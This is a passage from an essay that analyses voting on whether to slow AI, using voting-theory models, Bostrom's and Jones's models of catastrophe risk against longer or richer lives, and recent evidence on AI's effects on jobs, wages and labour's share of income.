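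If voters pass a reform by mistake, they find out how it affects them, and a disappointed majority can vote to repeal it. If they reject one by mistake, nobody learns who would have gained, so a second vote goes the same way. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that this creates a bias towards the status quo. They point to Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the strongest defender of the new policy.

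A pause in AI would likewise keep the translators who would have thrived with better tools from finding out, so support for the pause could outlast the reasons for it. Fast AI, however, may be much harder to undo than a tariff cut, because changing the law would not reverse a catastrophe or restore lost careers. People also adapt. A 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's article, also called *Resistance to Reform*, notes that a reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it, and that they will then vote to keep it even if they would have rejected it had they known in advance how it would affect them. If thousands of translators retrained to supervise AI systems, a later majority for fast AI would not show that the first vote had been right.

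### Why other people's support can be a bad sign

In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, the uncertain voters expect to lose. *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2025) describes a stranger case, in which voters reject a policy although nearly all of them expect to gain from it.

Their simplest example has three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol, and two policies. One policy gives each voter a payoff of 0. The other, which could stand for fast AI, gives two of them 2 and the third −3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Each voter's expected payoff from the second policy is one third, so all three would vote for it if they didn't know who would lose. If they did know, it would still win by two to one.

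Now give each voter a small chance of privately learning what the policy would do to her. Informed voters simply vote for their interest. Suppose the uninformed vote against fast AI, and consider Ann, who is uninformed. Her vote matters only if Bella and Carol disagree. Whoever voted for fast AI must then be an informed winner, because nobody else votes for it. The other one is probably uninformed, like Ann. One of the two winning places has therefore gone, and Ann and the other uninformed voter are about equally likely to have the second. Ann's chance of winning has dropped from two thirds to about one half, at which she expects to lose one half:

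$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2-\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3=-\tfrac{1}{2}$$

So she votes against fast AI, and the other uninformed voters do too, for the same reason. Fast AI wins the vote only when both winners learn their payoffs. If each voter has a 10 percent chance of learning hers, that happens 1 percent of the time.

There is also a good equilibrium, in which the uninformed vote for fast AI. A lone vote against it must then come from the informed loser, so Ann can be sure that she is a winner, and she votes for it too. The same voters with the same information can end up with either policy, depending on what they expect of one another. If they could see that hardly anyone was informed, they would all vote for fast AI.

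Whether the bad equilibrium exists depends on what a voter infers about her own prospects from good news for others. Such news may mean that there are many winners, which is encouraging, or that others have taken the winning places. Ali and colleagues call the choice adversely correlated if, for at least one number up to half of the other voters, an uninformed voter would expect to lose if she learned that that many others had received good news and none had received bad news. They prove that when private information is rare, the policy that looks worse to everyone beforehand can win if the choice is adversely correlated, and almost never wins otherwise.

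However, fast AI can be voted down even when many voters have private information. In the earlier example of 100 voters, 60 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1. If everyone starts with the same 60 percent chance of gaining, each expects to gain 0.2 from fast AI. But an uninformed voter who imagines a tie assumes that about 50 informed winners are voting for it. That leaves only about 10 winners among the other 50 people, so the uninformed voter is more likely to lose than gain. By Ali and colleagues' formula for large electorates, fast AI can be voted down in this way as long as fewer than three quarters of voters know how it would affect them.

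Whether the choice is adversely correlated depends on the kind of news voters receive. It never is when they learn only how many people would gain, but when they learn only who is first in line to gain, it is adversely correlated whenever losses are large enough compared with gains. A forecast of economic growth from AI would therefore create less suspicion than a story about which companies are getting rich from it. In an extension of the model, some voters belong to an elite who gain whenever anyone else does, and a larger elite makes the remaining voters more suspicious. Payments to the losers lessen suspicion by reducing their losses.

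Ali and colleagues use this theory to explain the American bank bailout of 2008. The House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September, amid protests that it would enrich Wall Street at everyone else's expense. The bill passed on 3 October, after a market collapse had made the danger to the whole economy obvious. The reversal fits the theory, but also simpler ones, since the collapse gave legislators a good reason to change their minds whether or not they had been suspicious before.

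Unlike Fernandez and Rodrik's result, this one depends on voters treating one another's votes as information. People who considered only their own odds would vote for fast AI. People often draw informal conclusions from what others support, though, and these can work against slowing AI as easily as for it. If the largest AI companies supported a pause, many people would suspect the companies of trying to protect themselves from competitors, and might vote against a pause that would have been good for most people.

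### When aggregation is still possible

Bad equilibria are less of a threat if news moves voters in the same direction on balance. In *Condorcet’s Jury Theorem without Symmetry* (2024), Heese and Lauermann first show how voting can fail when all voters share an interest. Three experts follow their own evidence, and everyone else splits equally between the two options regardless of the evidence. However large the electorate, the vote is only as reliable as a majority of the three experts, which is right about 90 percent of the time if each expert is right 80 percent of the time. They then show that such failures disappear if every voter has at least a tiny chance of being a partisan, who favours one option whatever the facts are. The result also covers voters with different preferences and sources of information, but only if they meet a condition like Bhattacharya's.

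*The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) considers voters who can plan together in groups and whose preferences differ but are not directly opposed. If no group, however large, could do better by changing its votes together, a large electorate almost always makes the choice that an informed majority would make.

Deng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences*, found that voting fails to pool information when two groups have opposite interests and are close in size. Suppose the office workers are 60 percent of the electorate and the manual workers are the rest. Everyone's evidence about who will gain is right 80 percent of the time, and the office workers vote according to theirs. Only 48 percent of all voters are then office workers voting for their true interest, so if fast AI would benefit office workers, the manual workers can defeat it by all voting against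 it. If the office workers were 65 percent of the electorate, that share would be 52 percent, and the manual workers could not outvote them.

Deng and colleagues show that majority voting has no stable outcome when the majority is below a certain size. Below a second threshold, which is sometimes lower, no other voting procedure that meets some mild conditions would work either. Better evidence lowers the majority that the larger group needs. A ballot among the office workers before the main vote would also lower it, if they could keep manual workers out of that ballot. Goodin and Spiekermann recommend this kind of ballot to their Masses. In Deng and colleagues' model, members of a group can agree on how to vote but do not share their evidence first.

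The smaller group can do this damage only if it is well organised. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) studies elections in which only a limited number of voters can coordinate. If that number is below a certain threshold, there is an equilibrium in which the informed majority's choice almost always wins in a large electorate. The threshold stays above zero even when the majority is only slightly more than half. A slim majority of office workers could therefore still get the policy that is better for them, as long as no union, party or industry group could coordinate too large a share of the vote.

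## Does the risk of catastrophe give everyone alive the same interest?

Voting pools information best when news of danger would lead everyone to favour the same option, and the danger of human extinction looks like the clearest case. Workers, owners, patients and investors would all die, whatever they had hoped to gain from faster AI. If slowing AI is mainly a way to avoid extinction, the shared-interest assumption holds after all, and Condorcet's theorem applies.

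The argument is strongest if catastrophe is nearly certain. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI risk, take this position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of the systems they train, and that a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at almost every mental task) with the wrong goals would kill everyone. They want nations to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A voter who believes them has reason to support the ban whatever her age or occupation.

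The agreement weakens if catastrophe is only possible, because two people who both very much want to survive can still differ in how much risk they would take for a longer or better life. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the danger of extinction from AI, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having a dangerous operation for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that everyone will die if anyone builds it. Bostrom replies that everyone will die without it too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

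### How much risk is worth taking?

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. A launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, and otherwise leads to medicine that makes people live longer. It raises a person's life expectancy if

$$(1-x)\,L_{\text{after}}>L_{\text{now}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad x<1-\frac{L_{\text{now}}}{L_{\text{after}}}$$

where *L*<sub>now</sub> is her remaining life expectancy without superintelligence and *L*<sub>after</sub> is her life expectancy if the launch succeeds. Bostrom puts the first at 40 years, roughly the world average. For the second he uses 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. The break-even risk is then 97 percent.

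That figure generously assumes that the new medicine reaches everybody, that nobody would discover it without superintelligence, and that a person's thousandth year is worth as much to her as her fiftieth. Bostrom also takes a person-affecting view, which judges the choice only by its effects on people already alive. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33 percent.

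The rule also applies to individuals. Suppose a patient has 10 years left, a student has 60, and success would give each of them 20 more. Launching then raises the patient's life expectancy if the risk is below 67 percent, but raises the student's only if it is below 25 percent. At a risk of 40 percent, launching raises the patient's life expectancy from 10 years to 18 and lowers the student's from 60 to 48. Both want to live as long as possible and know the same facts, but their interests conflict at any risk between 25 and 67 percent.

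| If the launch succeeds | Break-even risk, 10 years left | Break-even risk, 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 more years of life | 67% | 25% |
| Life expectancy of 1,400 years | 99.3% | 95.7% |

If two people each stand to gain 1,400 years, the conflict between them nearly disappears, because the years either could lose are few by comparison. However, their shared interest is in gambling rather than caution. Even at a 90 percent risk of catastrophe, both would gain on average from an immediate launch if the only alternative were never to launch.

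It is hard to believe that a patient with ten good years left should accept a 99 percent chance of dying today. Bostrom acknowledges that most people value extra years less as their lives get longer, and his later models account for this using estimates from health economics. Applying his main estimate to the patient lowers her break-even risk only from 99 to 97 percent. Anyone who finds that figure absurd probably rejects something more basic in the model than how it values very long lives.

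### When waiting is an option

Slowing AI usually means launching later, not never. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe every year, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. The delay that maximises a person's life expectancy is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the person's annual death rates before and after a successful launch. Put another way, she should wait until the risk has fallen to

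$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

If safety research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best delay for someone with 40 years left to live is eight months when the initial risk is 20 percent and a little over nine years when it is 50 percent. The best delay can be shorter if the research progresses more slowly, because each year of waiting reduces the risk less, and it is also shorter if the research progresses much faster, because the work is soon done.

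Even with 1,400 years to gain, the patient and the student disagree sharply about when to launch. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the patient should launch once the risk is below 48 percent, while the student should wait until it is below 13 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the patient wants a delay of about four months and the student wants nearly 13 years, because the student has time to wait for the risk to fall and the patient might not live that long.

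The same model also applies to a vote on a five-year pause. The table shows how high the initial risk must be before the pause would give each person a longer life expectancy than launching immediately.

| Annual reduction in risk | Patient, 10 years left | Student, 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 61% | 17% |
| 50% | 40% | 8% |

If the risk is 30 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the student should vote for the pause and the patient against it. These figures are rough because the model holds each person's yearly chance of dying constant, when it actually rises with age. A more realistic model would change the numbers, but the patient would still have less time to wait.

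People of the same age can also disagree about when to launch. With a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and no safety progress, someone with 40 years left who values all future years equally should launch at once. If she gives each year 3 percent less weight than the year before, she should never launch. Impatience is a reason for caution here because most of the benefit of success lies centuries away. If success would also make life much better straight away, impatience could instead be a reason to launch earlier.

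### The old, the sick and the poor

Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer earlier launch dates than people who are comfortable and secure. This is because the old and sick have less time to wait, while the poor and miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. By his rule, a person whose life expectancy would rise from 40 to 60 years after a successful launch breaks even at a 33 percent risk of catastrophe if her life would be no better than now, but at 67 percent if it would be twice as good.

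Prioritarians believe that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. On this view, the best delay overall is shorter, because the worse off tend to gain more from an early launch. Poor countries have younger populations, and young people can wait longer. Bostrom replies that this does not cancel the effect, because people in rich countries still have more years left on average, although the gap is much smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth.

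It is less clear whether the old count as worse off, since they have fewer years left but have already lived longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens someone's claim to more years. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose of the treatment. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects these to be shortest for people now around 80, since the young will benefit from decades of medical progress. The interests of people around 80 would then get extra weight, which again favours an earlier launch.

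On a different view, about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. This would favour a much longer delay, because the old would have little left to gain and the young could still lose most of a normal life. Bostrom thinks people find this view attractive because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose, but weaker evidence about whether they would risk those lives for several more centuries.

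### Growth against extinction

In Bostrom's models, most of the benefit of superintelligence comes from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept for higher living standards alone. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. Society should keep using it as long as

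$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}\leq\frac{g}{\delta}$$

where *u*(*c*) is the welfare a person gets from consumption *c*, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the annual risk. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, whose year of life is worth around $250,000 and who consumes around $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so it makes sense to use AI for a while, until people become rich enough that their lives are worth ten years of consumption.

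How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

At a risk aversion of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. At 2 or more, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so further growth soon stops being worth the danger. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI in any of the three cases. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up", so the table is more useful for comparing attitudes to risk than for setting policy.

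The model also implies a conflict between rich and poor. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7*c* − 1 years of a person's own consumption, where *c* is that person's consumption relative to the American average. This comes to 2.5 years for someone with half the average and 13 for someone with twice the average. The poorer person would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to 4 percent for another year of 10 percent growth, the average American up to 1.7 percent, and the richer person up to 0.8 percent. If the actual risk were 1 percent a year, the richer person would want to stop at once, while the other two would continue. At 2 percent, only the poorer person would continue.

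This conclusion assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage. A poor person who loses her job to AI, or lives where its benefits don't arrive, has no such reason to take the risk.

Jones then adds longer lives in a second model, where society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts AI. With growth of 10 percent a year, the highest acceptable risk is about 5 percent at a risk aversion of 2 and 2 percent at a risk aversion of 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7 and 3 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent. Longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the risk of death.

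Much of the apparent conflict over catastrophe may therefore be a disagreement about facts. Of two people with the same attitude to risk, one might accept at most a 5 percent chance of catastrophe because they expect AI only to make them richer, while the other might accept up to 29 percent because they expect it to double their lifespan. Better information could settle that disagreement, but it would not give the patient more time to wait.

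### What people care about besides their own lives

These models treat people as caring only about their own lives, and many critics object to that. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end and want to live in a world they understand. He thought the planner in the surgery analogy decides when to operate without considering the patient's own wishes.

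Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a complicated moral question and would not defend it as the whole truth. He argued that the effects of caring about family roughly cancel out, because concern for grandchildren gives the old a reason to wait longer, while concern for parents and grandparents gives the young a reason to hurry.

Concern for family reduces the conflict, even if it leaves the average preferred date unchanged. Suppose that the student is the patient's grandson, that success would give each of them 20 more years, and that each cares equally about both lives. Together they have 70 years left, which would rise to 110. Both now break even at a risk of 36 percent, so they no longer disagree. Most people probably care less than this about their relatives, and some have no young or old relatives, so some conflict remains.

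Concern for humanity's survival favours caution among people of every age. Another participant, habryka, argued that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a standard that ignores this concern does not represent even their interests. He compared such a standard to the outlook of someone willing to kill others to live longer. Bostrom replied that, in practice, governments come closer to serving living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. That may be true, but a voter can put living people first and still be unwilling to risk human extinction for an extra twenty years of life.

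In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström guesses, without survey evidence, that an average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse. If he is right, people's preferences conflict much less than Bostrom's figures suggest, and almost everyone would favour slowing AI. People might answer differently if they had just received a terminal diagnosis.

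Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. This requirement would stop a few companies from deciding for everyone, but it would not protect a minority with different interests. A majority of voters like the patient could consent to a 40 percent risk that reduces the student's expected life by 12 years.

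The effects of both success and catastrophe might also be spread less equally than the models assume. One commenter worried that powerful people could align superintelligence to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which would give the rest of the population little reason to take the gamble at any age. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and suggests reading the probability of catastrophe as the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones makes the same simplification but acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. The two cases also differ in who has an interest in preventing them. Extinction threatens everyone, but a smaller catastrophe might mainly threaten people without money, shelter or political protection,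 and others could accept that risk more easily.

### When would people of all ages want the same pause?

People of all ages have the same interest when the risk of catastrophe is low enough. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, neither the patient nor the student gains from waiting once the risk is below 13 percent.

The patient and the student also agree, at least at first, when the risk is very high. If the risk is 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the patient should want a delay of about nine years and the student one of about fifty. Both would vote for a ban today, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend, and disagree only about when to lift the ban. By the time the patient wanted to lift it, new voters might have taken her place. Bostrom worries that a pause could continue indefinitely this way if the people with influence are always healthy and not yet old, and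 so always have reason to wait.

The most useful agreement is possible at levels of risk between these extremes. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI as capable as humans across most mental work. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, the annual rate of safety progress is 70 percent for the first few months, 25 percent for the following year, and 10 percent or less after that. If AGI is five years away and today's risk is 50 percent, the best pause after it arrives is about 16 months. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing before its full deployment.

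A burst of progress like this can lead the patient and the student to prefer the same launch date. Suppose the risk is 50 percent when AGI arrives, and safety research reduces it by 70 percent in the first year and 5 percent a year after that. During the first year, the patient would launch only if the risk fell below 8 percent, and the student only if it fell to about 1 percent. It is still 15 percent at the end of the year, so both prefer to wait until then. Progress then slows, which raises the risk they should accept to 66 percent for the patient and 23 percent for the student. Since 15 percent is below both, they want to launch on the same day, and so does everyone with between 10 and 60 years left to live.

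The agreement depends on how suddenly progress slows. If progress continued at 10 percent a year after the first year instead of 5, the student would want to wait about 16 months longer than the patient. Nobody knows which is more likely. The economist Li Gan points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a later model of AI regulation, that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In the paper's main scenario, devoting all of a company's computing power to safety halves the danger every 2.9 months, a reduction of about 94 percent a year. That is much faster than Bostrom assumes even for the months just after AGI arrives, but it is based on a forecasting group's judgments, not on data.

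Treatments for ageing could also remove much of the conflict. If they arrived before AGI, the patient could wait almost as long as the student. Bostrom agrees that this would favour longer delays. In one of his scenarios with a 50 percent risk, the best pause after AGI rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate has already fallen to the level he expects from superintelligence. Several of his critics would rather pursue such treatments directly than gamble on superintelligence to provide them. He replies that progress on ageing has been slow so far, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

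## Which workers and firms gain or lose if AI slows?

Two people who agree on the risk of catastrophe can still disagree about slowing AI because it would affect their incomes differently. Suppose a publisher pays a translator $60,000 a year, and AI could do the same work for $20,000. The translator could lose her job, or keep it at lower pay because the publisher now has an alternative. If the publisher switches to AI, the $40,000 saved goes to readers if publishers compete on price, to the publisher's owners if they don't, and to the AI company if it can raise its prices. Cheaper translation also makes more books worth translating, which creates work for editors, and readers spend their savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Slowing AI would delay both the translator's losses and the gains to others.

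Much depends on who gets the $40,000. In a speech covered by Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said that AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", with widely shared gains, if AI companies keep competing. He said that if a few companies win, most of the gains could go to their owners. Ordinary consumers would lose much more from slowing AI in the first case than in the second.

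### Employee, consumer and shareholder

The translator also buys things, and her pension fund may own shares in AI companies. Suppose over the next ten years fast AI would lower translators' pay by 5 percent, lower prices by 2 percent and raise the value of shares by 10 percent. The table gives the approximate effect on three people who each earn $60,000 and spend all of it.

| Person | Pay | Prices | Shares | Total |
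|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator with no shares | −$30,000 | +$12,000 | $0 | −$18,000 |
| Translator with $200,000 in shares | −$30,000 | +$12,000 | +$20,000 | +$2,000 |
| Nurse with $50,000 in shares | $0 | +$12,000 | +$5,000 | +$17,000 |

Although the two translators do the same work, they have opposite interests in whether AI slows. But shares can make up for only small losses. If the second translator lost her job and earned $40,000 elsewhere, she would need about $1.9 million in shares to break even.

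The richest tenth of American households own nearly three quarters of total household wealth and the poorer half own 2 percent, according to figures cited by Barr and reported in a Taiwanese news article, 方 (2026), *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均*. For most people, AI's effect on their wages and on prices will matter far more than its effect on their savings.

### The missing office jobs

The largest estimate of lost work in the United States in 2026 comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two groups found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million that growth at the 2005–19 rate would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.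 The researchers think employers are mostly holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

The shortfall of 1.5 million is how far white-collar employment fell below its trend, whatever the cause. Growth about two thirds of a percentage point slower each year after 2019 would produce the whole gap. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes.

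Their figures on job advertisements are better evidence about AI because they include a comparison. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. Still, industries that use a lot of AI may also have over-hired more during the pandemic. Adecco Group's *The shrinking ladder* (2026) found that hiring in AI-exposed entry-level roles was already slowing before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that AI then accelerated the decline.

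Adecco and RAISE US both have some stake in the subject. Adecco is a staffing company, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners. These partners would presumably rather see workers retrain than AI slow down.

Employers' own explanations point to a smaller effect. According to 方, US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, more than twice the AI total for all of 2025. But in October they blamed it for only 1,265. Employers may prefer to blame AI rather than falling sales, and these counts leave out people who were never hired.

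If the losses do come mainly from people not being hired, many of those who lose will never know it. A graduate who gets no interviews can't tell whether the reason is AI, interest rates or her CV. This is worse than the problem Fernandez and Rodrik describe, because their voters were uncertain before the reform but found out afterward whether they had lost.

### Call centres

Call centres allow a narrower test because chatbots clearly do answer routine questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide call centre employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight consecutive quarters, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and the peak.

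Revelio, a workforce data company, also compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, call centres stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing. A general slump in office work therefore can't explain the call centres' decline, but causes other than AI that are specific to call centres still could, such as customers using apps instead of the telephone.

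Work can also move between countries. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that Philippine outsourcing employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still growing. That figure covers more than call centres, but Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (2026) describes rapid growth in overseas call centres specifically. Revelio found that the decline began in rich countries. So a worker in Manila may have gained some of the work that a worker in Ohio lost, even as the worldwide total fell.

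The case for slowing AI depends at least as much on what happens to people who leave their jobs. In the middle-income countries, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

A pause in developing new models might not help customer service workers much, because call centres could keep installing existing chatbots. In a survey of 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025, Gartner (2026) found that 31 percent had already laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. A government would have to slow deployment to protect those jobs.

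### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers, with most of the rest going to owners. In American business, it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). By a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of US income in the third quarter and are on track to fall below half over a full year for the first time since 1929 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). The two measures have different denominators, so the gap between them does not show a three-point fall in one quarter.

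Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of national income happened too early for AI to have caused it. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the share from 1947. It peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. At least nine of the thirteen percentage points lost since 1960 were therefore lost before chatbots existed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind recent record profit margins also largely predate AI. He attributes them to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending.

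The recent fall in labour's share is harder to interpret. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, compares it with earlier declines. According to S&P Global's summary (2026), the share fell much as it had around earlier recessions, and it fell within all industries. If AI were the main cause, one would expect a steeper fall in the industries that use it most. After correcting for customs duties, Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, finds no decline in labour's share since ChatGPT's release. Businesses have recently paid much more in these duties, which count as part of their output but go to neither workers nor owners.

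Even if AI caused labour's share of income to fall, workers would not necessarily be worse off. If fast AI raised output from 100 to 130 and wages from 60 to 66, labour's share would drop from 60 to 51 percent while workers earned 10 percent more. The share helps show who gains more from AI, but not whether a particular worker gains at all, which she needs to know when deciding how to vote.

### Who is most exposed?

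Wages may be falling behind in occupations more exposed to AI, even where employment is not. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to divide 321 occupations into more and less exposed, then compares how pay and employment changed in each group after 2023. The more exposed occupations had a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth relative to the others and no detectable loss of jobs. The decline was 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners had no significant decline.

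The study comes from Apollo, an investment firm. Its comparison controls for anything that affected all occupations equally in a given year, but not for shocks specific to low-paid work. American low-wage pay rose unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some slowdown in its growth was likely anyway. The effect is also largest among service workers, which is odd because their work is often physical.

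McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation in the next decade. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport, while about 60 percent of the growing employment is in the two highest-paid fifths. Only one worker in seven could move into a growing job with little or no retraining, partly because about 85 percent of those jobs require credentials. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour, so a slower pace could spare several million people from having to change occupation.

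Age also affects who gains or loses. Barr sees the first signs of AI replacing workers among the young and inexperienced, which fits the missing entry-level job advertisements. In Bostrom's models, the young also had more reason to wait, because they had more years to lose in a catastrophe. A student worried about her first job and a retired shareholder could therefore disagree about slowing AI for both reasons, although the student would also have longer to enjoy any growth AI brings.

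### Slowing AI to give workers time

Suppose AI could replace 100 translators like the one above, and suitable new jobs, at $50,000 a year, open up for only 20 of them each year. If publishers replace all 100 at once, 20 move straight away and the rest wait, the last of them for four years. They wait a total of 200 person-years, each earning $30,000 a year from odd jobs in the meantime. If publishers replace 20 a year instead, nobody waits. The translators earn $6 million more in total, but readers lose the $8 million that faster replacement would have saved them.

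Whether that is worth it depends on how much weight a dollar for the translators has. Slowing is worthwhile if

$$\omega\,(w_0-w_1)>s$$

where *w*<sub>0</sub> is a translator's present pay, *w*<sub>1</sub> is what she would earn if replaced today, *s* is the annual saving from replacing her, and *ω* is the value of a dollar to her relative to a dollar for readers. While she would have to wait for a new job, *ω* must exceed 40/30, or 1.33. Once a job is open to her, she would lose only $10,000 a year by moving, so *ω* must exceed 4. Anyone who puts the weight between those figures should support a slowdown that ends when the queue does.

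A common assumption is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. If readers earn about $60,000, the translators' losses while waiting then have an average weight of about 1.4, which is just enough. If most readers were poorer than the translators, it would not be. (Paying the translators while they wait would cost $6 million instead of $8 million, provided that someone actually paid.)

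The economists Nils Lehr and Pascual Restrepo argue in *Optimal Gradualism* (2022) that a temporary tax on a new technology can raise welfare, because a sudden change hurts people more than a gradual one when they need time to adjust. They derive how high the tax should be at each date and find that it falls as workers move to other jobs. They apply the method to the automation of routine jobs, accounting for the income taxes and assistance that already reduce workers' losses.

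*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, reaches a similar answer for workers who can't change occupations. It finds that a government should tax robots until the current generation of routine workers retires. On that reasoning, the translator ten years from retirement has a claim to about ten years of protection, while a student who can still choose another career has none.

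In *Inefficient Automation*, Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi find a case for slowing automation even if the government doesn't want to redistribute. In their model, displaced workers are slow to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate, so they automate too quickly.

The best-known estimate of how large a tax on robots should be is small. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning consider a government that can tax income but cannot compensate people according to how much robots cost them. A robot tax then narrows pay gaps slightly but sacrifices some production. Using evidence on how industrial robots affected American wages, they estimate that the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent. A 3.7 percent tax would raise the cost of the AI translation from $20,000 to $20,740, and the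 publisher would still switch. They also show that the best tax can fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, so a bigger disruption does not automatically justify slowing AI more. But their model leaves out the years of waiting, which are the main reason for slowing in the translators' case.

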